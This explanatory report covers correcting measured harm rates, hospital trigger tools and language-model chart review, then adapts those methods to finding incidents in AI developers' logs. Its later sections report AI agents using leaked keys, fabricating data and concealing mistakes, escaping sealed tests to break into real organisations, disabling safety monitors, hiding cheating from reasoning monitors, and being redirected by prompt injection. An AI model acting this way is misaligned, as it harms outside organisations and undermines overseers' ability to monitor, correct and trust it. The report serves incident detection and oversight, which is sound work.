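Reviewers miss some events and record others that did not happen. If their sensitivity and specificity are known, the Rogan-Gladen estimator can correct the measured rate for both kinds of error:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

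The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. The inside reviewers in North Carolina had a sensitivity of 49 percent and a specificity of 94 percent, so their false-positive rate was 6 percent. If those values held for the whole study, the share of admissions with harm would rise from the measured 18 percent to (0.18 − 0.06) ÷ (0.49 − 0.06), or 28 percent. A lower sensitivity would raise the estimate further.

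The correction works poorly for rare events, because most of the records that reviewers mark may be false positives. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 records contain an event. Reviewers find 80 of these 100 events but also mark 3 percent of the other 9,900 records by mistake, which adds 297. The measured rate is 3.77 percent. The corrected rate then depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate:

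| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected rate of events |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 4.0% | −0.3% |

To measure a false-positive rate of 3 percent to within half a percentage point, a hospital would need to test its reviewers on about 4,500 records known to contain no event, which few hospitals are likely to do.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. Among 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3 percent. The correction reduced this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so an ordinary 95 percent interval would run from −5 to 10 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which earlier researchers had measured on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If two of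 the 32 had tested positive, the corrected rate would have been negative.

Researchers often replace a negative result with zero, but the result may be negative only because they assumed too many false positives, so the zero does not show that no events happened. Error rates can also differ between groups of records. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of people checking alarms about faulty machines, assumed false-positive rates of 5 to 10 percent for easy groups and 15 to 30 percent for a hard one, and corrected each group separately. Edwards and colleagues warn that sensitivity and specificity must come from data that fit the study, and they consider the lack of such data perhaps the biggest barrier to using the method.

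False positives affect the capture rate too. If 20 of the 200 events in the first example were not real and staff had reported none of those 20, the capture rate should be 30 ÷ 180, or 17 percent.

When events are rare, removing the false positives is usually better than correcting for them. In the example with 10,000 records, reviewers marked 377, few enough for a second, more qualified reader to check each one. If that reader rejected all the false positives and kept the 80 real events, the hospital would only have to divide the measured rate of 0.8 percent by the sensitivity of 80 percent to get the true rate of 1 percent. To measure that sensitivity, it would still need a set of records known to contain events. At a rate of 1 percent, it would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen records thoroughly to find 100 of them.

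## Computer triggers and language models as hospital record reviewers

A hospital that reviews 20 records a month would need more than 40 years to read 10,000, while software can screen that many in a day or two. Hospitals have tried software rules that search structured data, such as drug orders and laboratory results, and more recently language models that read clinicians' notes.

### From a rule to a confirmed event

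An electronic trigger starts with a rule about structured data, which is recorded in fixed fields rather than free text. A simple rule might be "any order for naloxone" or "any blood glucose below 50 milligrams per decilitre". When an entry matches the rule, the software raises an alert. A pharmacist, nurse or physician then opens the record and decides whether care harmed the patient.

A computer rule has to be more precise than a trigger on paper. A nurse who sees that haemoglobin fell by a quarter can judge whether the earlier result is a fair comparison, but for software somebody has to specify which two results to compare and how far apart in time they can be. In *Comparison of traditional trigger tool to data warehouse based screening*, O'Leary, Devisetty and colleagues wrote 51 automated queries based on 33 traditional triggers.

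The computer at LDS Hospital looked for sudden orders to stop a drug, as well as antidotes and abnormal laboratory results. Each day it listed possible drug injuries, including those reported by staff. The pharmacist who checked the list rated the severity of each injury and used a standard scoring method to judge whether a drug had caused it.

Over 18 months, Classen and colleagues confirmed 731 drug injuries among 36,653 patients, compared with nine identified by traditional methods. Staff had reported 92 of the 731, or 13 percent, and they attributed another 631 to automated signals, which leaves eight unexplained. The staff reports alone are ten times the number found by traditional methods, so part of the improvement probably came from better reporting rather than from the signals.

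About nine in ten of the injuries were predictable or dose-dependent reactions. In the later federal studies, hospital staff often did not report known side effects because they did not consider them harm. A rule triggered by diphenhydramine flags a patient with an itchy rash whether or not staff consider the rash harm, but the pharmacist still has to decide whether to count it.

### A trigger for sudden deterioration

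An order for naloxone points to one kind of harm, but many kinds can make a patient suddenly worse. In *An electronic trigger based on care escalation to identify preventable adverse events*, Bhise, Sittig and colleagues (2017) searched 88,428 hospital stays for those in which, within 15 days of admission, the patient was transferred to intensive care or staff called the rapid response team, which comes to the bedside when a patient deteriorates. The search matched 887 stays.

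Very sick patients often deteriorate because of their disease. Bhise and colleagues therefore kept only younger patients with few other illnesses, whose deterioration they thought was more likely to have a preventable cause. Two physicians independently read each of the 92 remaining records.

The physicians found a preventable event in 41 of the 92, a positive predictive value of 44.6 percent. Of these events, 24 involved drugs, seven were diagnostic errors, four were falls, four were complications of procedures and two were infections. The physicians agreed on 79 percent of the records, with a kappa of 0.57. At Duke, 68 percent of the naloxone alerts marked real harm, but the pharmacist there also counted harm that was not preventable, so comparing that figure with the 44.6 percent does not show which trigger is better.

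The 41 events are probably a tiny part of the preventable harm that occurred. In the Massachusetts study, about 7 percent of admissions had a preventable event. At that rate, about 6,200 of the 88,428 stays would have had one, and the trigger would have found fewer than 1 percent of them. The two studies covered different patients and defined events differently, but those differences could hardly explain a 150-fold gap. The escalation trigger is useful for finding cases to learn from, but not for estimating how much harm a hospital causes.

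### Why a stricter rule misses more

By limiting the search to younger, healthier patients, Bhise and colleagues saved their physicians from reading another 795 records. Some of those patients probably also deteriorated because of a preventable event. Suppose that was true of 80 of them, or about 10 percent:

| Rule | Records to read | Preventable events found | Positive predictive value | Share of these events found |
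|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any escalation of care | 887 | 121 | 14% | 100% |
| Escalation in younger, healthier patients | 92 | 41 | 45% | 34% |

The stricter rule triples the positive predictive value but misses two-thirds of the preventable events among patients whose care escalated. It would miss an 80-year-old man who went to intensive care after a tenfold overdose, because of his age and heart failure. Both rules would also miss anyone who was harmed without needing a higher level of care.

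A loose rule can flag far more records than reviewers can read. In *Multicenter Trial of the Emergency Department Trigger Tool for Adverse Event Detection*, Griffey, Schneider and colleagues screened 452,719 emergency records from three sites by computer and found at least one trigger in 187,345. At 20 minutes each, one reader would need more than 62,000 hours to review those. The researchers instead sampled records chosen for their high yield. A hospital that does this has to weight the results to estimate a total.

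### Language models that read the notes

Rules that search structured data cannot find harm that appears only in written notes. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, points out that hospitals record much important information about drug safety only in such notes. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a note and answer a question about it. Researchers can tell the model in plain words what harm to look for, without having to train it on thousands of labelled examples.

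In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to look for infections after surgery at Stanford. The model compared the notes from 5,299 operations in 2023 with the national definitions of a surgical infection, without access to laboratory results or scans. The reference standard was the hospital's routine surveillance, in which infection specialists had found 146 infections with help from a software filter that selects likely cases.

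The model flagged all 146, a sensitivity of 100 percent, but also 1,576 operations that the specialists did not count as infections. Its positive predictive value was therefore only 8.5 percent. The researchers read 50 of the false alarms and found three common mistakes:

- The model took a harmless collection of fluid for an infection.
- It treated any discharge from the wound as a sign of infection, even when the note called the fluid bloody or clear.
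- It flagged patients who had the operation to treat an infection they already had.

Although the model's measured sensitivity was perfect, by the rule of three it could still miss up to about 2 percent of infections like these. An infection that both the filter and the model missed would not appear in the results.

Specialists using the model would check 1,722 records instead of 5,299. Miranti and colleagues warn that this may overstate the benefit, because the hospital's existing filter already spares specialists some of that work. In interviews, two infection specialists described the model as an extra set of eyes that raised their confidence that "a no is really a no".

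A model's false alarms, like a human reviewer's, can easily outnumber the real events when harm is rare. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review, describes a model with about 95 percent sensitivity and about 94 percent specificity, but a positive predictive value of only about 15 percent. Those figures fit a harm rate of around 1 percent. The review concludes that such a model should help choose which records people read, but should not make the final decision.

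### Fixed rules for the final decision

Language models can raise fewer false alarms if they only extract facts, and ordinary code makes the decision. Trujillo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (2026), using 300 ambulance charts of children whose hearts had stopped. Two expert physicians had reviewed each chart for errors with epinephrine, the drug used to restart the heart.

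When the language model judged whether a child had received an overdose, it had a sensitivity of 90 percent and a positive predictive value of 72 percent. In the second version, the model only extracted details such as the child's weight and the doses, and code based on clinical guidelines did the calculation. The positive predictive value rose to 85 percent, but sensitivity fell to 79 percent. Most of the missed events occurred because the model failed to extract a weight or a dose, which the code needed to identify an overdose.

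These results are only a rough guide. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 97.9 percent for overdoses, but its results table gives 85 percent. The table also implies that about four in ten charts contained an overdose. If only one in 100 did and the error rates stayed the same, the second version's positive predictive value would be about 7 percent.

### From one hospital to another

A model that works on one hospital's notes may do worse elsewhere, because hospitals use different abbreviations and document care differently. *irAE-GPT* (Bejan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on the records of 442 patients from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and seven drug trials. The patients had taken immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour but can also make it attack healthy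 organs. Clinicians at the two hospitals had spent years reading the records and labelling these injuries, and an experienced clinician settled the difficult cases.

The researchers developed their instructions for the models on 30 Vanderbilt patients and used nearly the same wording at every site. However, they had to adapt the list of injuries and synonyms to match how each hospital's clinicians had labelled them. For example, Vanderbilt's clinicians had labelled colitis (inflammation of the bowel) and diarrhoea separately, while UCSF's had put them under one label.

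Bejan and colleagues report fairly high sensitivity but only moderate positive predictive value. The oncology pharmacy review puts the models' F1 score at 0.56 to 0.59 for patients at the two hospitals. F1 combines the two measures into a single number:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

If a model found 80 percent of the injuries, an F1 of 0.58 would mean that fewer than half of its alerts were correct. The models had particular trouble judging whether a treatment had caused an injury. A note can mention colitis as a possible side effect that the patient never had, or describe a real case that the doctor blames on something else.

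The similar scores at the two hospitals are encouraging, but they do not show that the models could screen all patients at a new hospital. Everyone in the UCSF group had definitely or probably been admitted because of one of these injuries, so the models only had to identify which injuries a patient had, rather than find the few injured patients in a large, mostly unharmed group.

Performance can also fall within one institution. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for six of the same injuries. It checks each note three times for an injury, and another step settles any disagreement. On 263 expert-labelled notes, it achieved an F1 of 0.92 for current injuries, or 0.78 without the repeated checks. This F1 also gives credit for recognising notes without an injury, so it is not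 comparable with the scores in *irAE-GPT*. The researchers then ran the system in the background for three months on 884 new notes, and its scores fell to between 0.72 and 0.79. They attribute the drop to changes in the patients and in how clinicians wrote their notes.

A list of 779 keywords did as well as some of the language models at detecting whether an injury was present, and better than others. Keywords could not show how severe an injury was or what had caused it. A hospital that only needs to choose which records to read could therefore try keywords first.

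### Reading every record, and reading it sooner

Software lets a hospital screen all its records instead of a sample. Gallifant and colleagues' system cost about two cents per note. Screening every record removes sampling error, which matters most for rare events. But it does not correct the software's own errors, such as missing all harm of a certain kind.

Hospitals can also find harm while it is still happening. Reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool wait at least 30 days after discharge, whereas the pharmacist at LDS Hospital received a new list every day. Patient Safety Solutions' *Using IHI's Global Trigger Tool* (2007) notes that reviewers who work this quickly can ask the clinicians what happened and may prevent further harm. In a press release carried by Newswise (1997), the LDS researchers said they had reduced the number and severity of drug injuries, partly by alerting doctors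 early enough to stop an injury from getting worse.

Early warnings complicate measurement, however. If an alert leads a pharmacist to have a drug stopped before it harms the patient, the alert looks like a false alarm. A system that prevents more harm could therefore have a lower positive predictive value. To interpret that figure, the hospital would have to record which alerts led staff to change treatment.

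### The people behind the reference standard

Researchers judge the software against human review, which Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues describe as the widely accepted gold standard. But human reviewers miss events and disagree with each other. ecancer's *AI tool offers more accurate detection of immune related adverse events* reports that a language model at Mass General Brigham found injuries that manual review had missed. If researchers treat the human labels as the truth, they count such a finding as a false alarm, and the model's positive predictive value looks lower than it is. Its sensitivity can look too high, because the calculation leaves out injuries that both the model and the reviewers missed.

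Software can make reviewers more consistent without making them more accurate. Gallifant and colleagues had 17 research staff label notes with and without the system's suggestions. With suggestions, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four. Agreement about the severity of current injuries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but usable for more than two people), rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85. Staff also got slightly more notes completely right, but their severity ratings were not clearly more accurate, so some of the extra agreement may have come from people accepting the same suggestion, correct or not.

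A hospital can guard against this by having some reviewers read records, including ones the software did not flag, before they see the software's output. A second group should settle disagreements without knowing which answer came from the software. The hospital would still have to define harm for both groups, including whether two days of nausea counts.

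## What AI developers' records contain and what could serve as triggers

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. Its record is spread across several systems, and the agent writes part of it, whereas a patient's chart is a single file written almost entirely by hospital staff.

### Where an agent leaves traces

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe a model that could not find some earnings figures a user wanted. It searched public code on GitHub for API keys, which are passwords that let a program use an online service, and tried to use disposable email accounts. Then it made the figures up. A reviewer could look for traces of such a run in five places:

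- The transcript contains the request, the model's written reasoning if the developer keeps it, and the final answer.
- Tool calls, which are usually part of the transcript, show each search or command and its result.
- Network and access logs show which outside addresses the agent's machine contacted, and which key or account somebody used to enter a service.
- The history of settings shows whether anyone issued a key, widened the agent's permissions or switched off a check.
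- Messages between people may include a user's complaint about wrong figures, or an engineer's question about an odd run.

These records differ in how much they depend on the agent's account. The harness, the software that runs the agent, records the tool calls, and other machines write the network and access logs. The model writes the reasoning and the answer. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the model presented its invented figures as data from the source the user had asked for. A reviewer who read only the answer would probably have seen nothing wrong.

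*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to explain an incident: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Reviewers who only count events need less, but they still have to know what the task allowed, because a connection to GitHub may be forbidden in one run and the purpose of another.

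The transcript also ends when the run ends. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that changed the system and left the machine unusable. The transcript of such a run would contain the commands, but the user's later complaint might be the only record that the computer no longer worked, much as some harm to patients appears only after they have gone home.

Developers keep many transcripts, since Anthropic was able to review 141,006 past runs. OpenAI seems to keep some for months. In September 2026 it published six cases it said it had observed in the previous six months, and the earliest dated from October 2025. If OpenAI first noticed that case within those six months, it still had usable records more than four months after the event.

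Less is public about the other records. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists several ways the company may learn of a safety incident: automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press and reviews of activity. OpenAI does not specify in the passage on incidents which logs it keeps or for how long.

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which an investigator can reconstruct an agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning. They also advise developers to preserve network logs after an incident, along with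 the tool calls that the system refused, which show what the agent tried to do.

This advice does not show what developers actually keep. Standards for these logs are still at an early stage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how its guidance on logging should change for AI.

### A proposed list of triggers

The triggers in the table below are proposals, and nobody has measured how often each one would mark a real event. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password, that no legitimate task would involve.

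| Trigger | Hospital counterpart | What it might flag | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connection from a test described as offline | Blood glucose below 50 | An agent that got past its network limits | Routine software downloads; an outdated description of the test |
| Use of a credential the task did not supply | Severe tear during birth | An agent using somebody else's access | A key that the user supplied later; an automatic login |
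| Contact with a canary | None | An agent outside its permitted area | A security scan; a curious employee |
| Run stopped by hand | Abrupt stop to a drug | Behaviour that alarmed an engineer | High cost; a stalled program; a mistake in the setup |
| Keys replaced in haste | Naloxone | Access that an agent misused or exposed | A departing employee; a key that somebody posted by accident |
| Machine rebuilt ahead of schedule | Transfer to intensive care | A system that an agent altered or broke into | Hardware failure; an early upgrade |
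| User undoing an agent's work | Return to the operating room | Damage or changes the user did not want | A change of mind; an ordinary bug |
| Sudden drop in log volume | Haemoglobin down by a quarter | Monitoring that has stopped | Fewer runs; new logging software |

Several of these signals appear in National Law Review's summary of the agencies' practices, which includes canaries, network limits, shutting down runs, revoking keys and rebuilding machines. The agencies recommend these practices as safeguards or incident responses, but each can leave a dated entry that a reviewer could search for months later. In three of OpenAI's six disclosed cases, as Fried and Sabin describe them, agents used unauthorised keys or uploaded files to public websites. These cases also support the credential trigger and suggest adding uploads to public sites to the list.

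A record that an access key was replaced is like a record that a patient was given naloxone. Each shows that somebody noticed a problem and acted on it, even if nobody reported it. Such triggers can find only events that somebody noticed. A network log is more like a laboratory result, because it records a forbidden connection automatically, even if nobody looks. Developers need both kinds of trigger, because staff in hospitals had not recognised much of the harm that went unreported.

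Each trigger would need an exact rule before software could search for it. A key replaced "in haste" might mean one replaced within 24 hours of a run that used it and outside the normal replacement schedule. Users of coding agents often undo work, so a rule that flagged every reversal would produce too many cases to review. Reviewers could start with cases in which a user restored files from a backup, and broaden the rule if most of those turned out to be real events.

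The table includes little that would reveal dishonest answers. Fried and Sabin report that during training of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. A model can do either without contacting a forbidden address or using anyone's key. To find such events, a person or a monitor has to read the transcript and check the answer against the sources, and the developer has to include runs in which no trigger fired in the sample.

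The agencies may also have left out a useful record. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, points out that the agencies tell developers to monitor the model, its harness, the host machine and the network, but not the accounts, permissions and tokens an agent uses to enter other systems. A security company stands to gain from more monitoring, but the point matters for the credential trigger because the service that accepts a key can record its use without relying on anything the agent writes.

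### Run, task or incident

A hospital samples patients and counts the events in each chart. A developer can sample runs too, but one event may span hundreds of runs. In another of OpenAI's cases, models used an internal software repository as a message board to pass requests and answers between separate training runs. A reviewer who opened one of those runs might see only an agent saving a small file, which agents do constantly.

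The choice of unit can greatly change the capture rate. Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 runs, 20 on each of 50 tasks. In 60 runs on 12 of the tasks, agents pass answers to each other through one shared folder. In three other runs, each on a different task, an agent uses a key it was never given, and the three cases are unrelated. Staff reported all the answer sharing but none of the key misuse.

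| Unit | Units with an event | Reported | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 63 | 60 | 95% |
| Task | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Incident | 4 | 1 | 25% |

If staff had reported the three misused keys and missed the shared folder, the rates would be 5, 20 and 75 percent.

Runs are the easiest to count, but a single large incident can dominate the result. Repeated attempts at one task also tend to go wrong in the same way, so 20 bad runs may be little more evidence than one. Counting tasks avoids this and shows which kinds of work lead to trouble. However, a developer may run one task thousands of times in training and another only once, and counting tasks gives both equal weight.

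Incidents are closest to what staff report and what a register contains, so they are the best unit for a capture rate. But someone has to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats several models' actions against the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one incident. OpenAI also grouped uploads from October and January into one case, and another case covers 27 summaries in which a model had inserted instructions to itself.

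Outsiders face the same problem when they add up what developers disclose. TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, but he puts the real number at over 80 by his own tally. He does not explain how he separated one event from another, so the difference may come partly from counting a large incident as several events.

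A developer could sample individual runs, then group them into incidents for counting. When reviewers found a suspect run, they would search for others that used the same key, folder or outside address, and count the connected runs as one incident. Large incidents would be much easier to find than small ones. In a random sample of one run in ten, the chance of including at least one of the 60 shared-folder runs is 99.8 percent, while the chance of including any particular misused-key run is 10 percent. The developer would have to correct for this difference before estimating the total number of incidents.

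### Two definitions of an event

Reviewers also need a rule for deciding which events count as incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The definition covers only measures that the operator imposed to limit the task or to keep humans in a position to oversee it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

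An SI control incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery. The agencies define a near-miss as an occurrence that fell short of an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

Unlike Griffin and Resar, who count injuries, the agencies therefore count broken limits. If an agent obeys a user's mistaken order and deletes the only copy of a file, the user is harmed but no control incident has occurred.

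OpenAI uses a different term, misalignment, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports the definition as behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Behaviour can meet this definition even if it is not significant and the model does not get past any control.

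The next table applies both definitions to five cases. OpenAI reported cases like the first three as misalignment. The other entries are interpretations.

| Case | SI control incident? | Misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a leaked key that it found online | Yes, if significant | Yes |
| A model invents earnings figures | Probably not | Yes |
| An agent uploads a file to a public site without asking the user | Only if significant and against the operator's rules | Yes |
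| An agent obeys hidden text on a web page and sends out private data | No | Unclear |
| An agent obeys a user's mistaken order to delete a file | No | Probably not |

The fourth case is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. This keeps the count focused on agents that depart from their orders on their own, but TechRadar's contributor calls it a blind spot that matters to organisations that could become victims. It also makes reviewers' work harder, because they have to find out why the agent acted, and the hidden text may be gone by then.

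The definition of an incident can determine whether an event is counted. In 2026, OpenAI's agents posted on a dormant German wiki. Researchers found about 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the activity also does not clearly fall under the EU code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm.

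The wiki activity would probably be an SI control incident, because the agencies give unauthorised contact with outsiders as an example. The same posts could count as no events, one event or 17,000, depending on the definition and the unit of counting.

Even with a definition, a developer must make several decisions before the review starts. The agencies set no threshold for "significant" and tell developers to choose their own criteria and severity scores. They list severity scoring as future work. The developer must also decide whether to count a forbidden action that the system blocked. Under the agencies' definitions, a blocked action could be a near-miss, which would need its own column.

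Mistakes in the setup of a test are harder to classify. According to TechRadar's contributor, test machines at Anthropic had a live internet connection, although the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. Suppose engineers tell an agent to break into a simulated company but give it a real company's address. The agent attacks an outsider by following its instructions. One reviewer might blame the engineers and record nothing, while another might say the agent should have noticed that the target was real.

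A developer could avoid some of these arguments by recording every event that meets either definition, along with any harm an agent causes while following orders, and marking which definition each event meets. It could then calculate a narrow rate and a broad rate from the same review, as researchers in Massachusetts could calculate one rate for all harm and another for preventable harm.

The number of cases OpenAI publishes cannot replace such a count, and OpenAI warns that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams investigate. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer and have no fixed deadline, so the published list at any moment probably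 underrepresents cases that affected outsiders.

### Gaps in the records

A developer can lose records without noticing. In November 2025, OpenAI split a large service into smaller ones and left out a setting that one of them needed to publish audit logs. These logs record administrative changes in customers' accounts, such as the creation or deletion of an API key, and don't contain transcripts. A second fault had disrupted log monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in log volume. It discovered the problem on 19 February 2026 because customers complained.

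Engineers fixed the fault in a little over two hours but could restore only part of the missing data. They could not recover who had made each change, and for some kinds of change they could reconstruct only the latest one. A reviewer looking for keys replaced in haste might therefore see that a key was deleted, but not whether an employee or a program deleted it. Three changes to a project's settings in one afternoon would look like one. OpenAI has since added an alarm for unexpected drops in each type of entry. Reviewers who find an empty log should first check that logging was working.

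Running the task again may not fill the gap. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a NIST workshop finding that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce.

A TechRadar contributor says that organisations affected by agents typically keep logs for 90 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm one incident. On a 90-day schedule, the victims' logs would have expired about a month before Google confirmed the incident. If a developer's own logs expired as quickly, the events most likely to be lost would be those that people were slow to notice. Staff probably report few of these, so the capture rate among the remaining events would be too high. A developer could copy the logs for a random sample of runs soon after the runs finish, then wait a month or two before reviewing them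 so that late complaints can come in.

Privacy limits what reviewers can read. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the agencies' call to preserve evidence with their retention schedules and their legal duties to protect privacy and minimize the personal data they hold. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually leave out an agent's written reasoning because it may be sensitive. A developer will probably find it easier to review its own training and test runs than its customers' conversations, but a rate measured in test runs may not predict the rate in customer use well.

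Sometimes no single organisation has the whole record. If a company uses an agent that a developer hosts, the developer has the transcript, while the company has the logs of the systems the agent changed. A reviewer at the developer might see the agent send a command and receive a success message, but not learn that the command deleted the wrong customer's orders.

Agents have also weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehaviour, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. The agencies advise developers to keep monitoring systems and logs out of agents' reach.

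A model's written reasoning can be very useful when it is candid. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Baker and others in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat on a test. But Baker and others also found that strong training pressure on the reasoning, such as penalising a model for writing about cheating, can lead the model to hide the cheating rather than stop. Suspicious reasoning is therefore a good trigger, but reviewers should check innocent-looking reasoning against the tool calls and logs, because it is weak evidence that nothing happened.

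## What AI developers found when they searched their past logs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own stored transcripts for similar cases. OpenAI also widened its search, and both companies were still publishing new cases in October.

### Anthropic's search for open connections

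Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It looked for evidence that Claude had done so from test environments that should have been sealed.

Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day, 23 July, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation. On 27 July Anthropic informed Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and contacted the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

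In each test, Claude had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about had left a connection open. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so its transcripts had been in storage for about three months.

The runs contained many clues. In one run, the model scanned about 9,000 targets. In another, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. Anthropic learned of this only from its own transcripts.

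Anthropic accepts that monitoring in real time, or reading transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, could have revealed the problem sooner. But it later estimated that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a reviewer keeping to the Global Trigger Tool's 20-minute limit could have read only a small part of one run's records.

### The transcripts the first search missed

Anthropic wanted to publish quickly, so it had used an AI agent for the search. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August 2026, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was preparing to review the incidents. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

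In this case the search did not include the transcript, as if a hospital had drawn its sample from a discharge list that left out one ward. Hospital reviewers can also miss events in charts they read, but more careful reading cannot fix a gap in what was searched. A developer could find the gap by comparing the transcripts it searched with a complete list of runs from the system that launches them.

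Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 percent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken people about three million hours at 20 minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

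This is much stronger evidence than the July review, but it does not rule out a fifth incident. Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, so finding them again was an easy test. The first stage also works only if the transcript shows some sign of internet access. If agents misuse an internal server, as OpenAI's agents did, the transcript may contain no public address.

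The second stage has a different weakness, because a model's written reasoning can mislead an AI reader. Anthropic ran a separate monitor, designed to catch sabotage and recklessness, on the first three incidents. In the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

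The reasoning helped in another incident, which Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed if the model had not noted in its reasoning that it was causing harm. A developer could therefore have an AI reviewer read each flagged transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

Nobody at Anthropic seems to have reported any of the four incidents before the reviews found them, which would make the capture rate zero out of four. With so few incidents, the true rate could be as high as 53 percent. That upper limit is calculated as if the incidents were independent, although all four came from misconfigured tests built by the same company.

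### A second look at the same runs

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written.

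The facts of the break-ins had not changed, but a reviewer counting misalignment might have recorded no events in July and three in the autumn. Hospital reviewers face a similar problem when they decide whether the treatment or the disease caused an injury, but they have only the chart. AI developers can also restart a model from a point in the transcript, change the evidence it sees, and observe what it does, a method Anthropic calls resampling.

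When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 stronger hints that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The third model, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped in only about 5 or 6 percent of attempts, so the good outcome was probably luck. Because a transcript shows only one way a run could have gone, a developer that counts only completed harm may overlook situations that would usually have ended badly. Repeatedly restarting runs from the same point, known as resampling, could help it decide which near-misses deserve the most attention.

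### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

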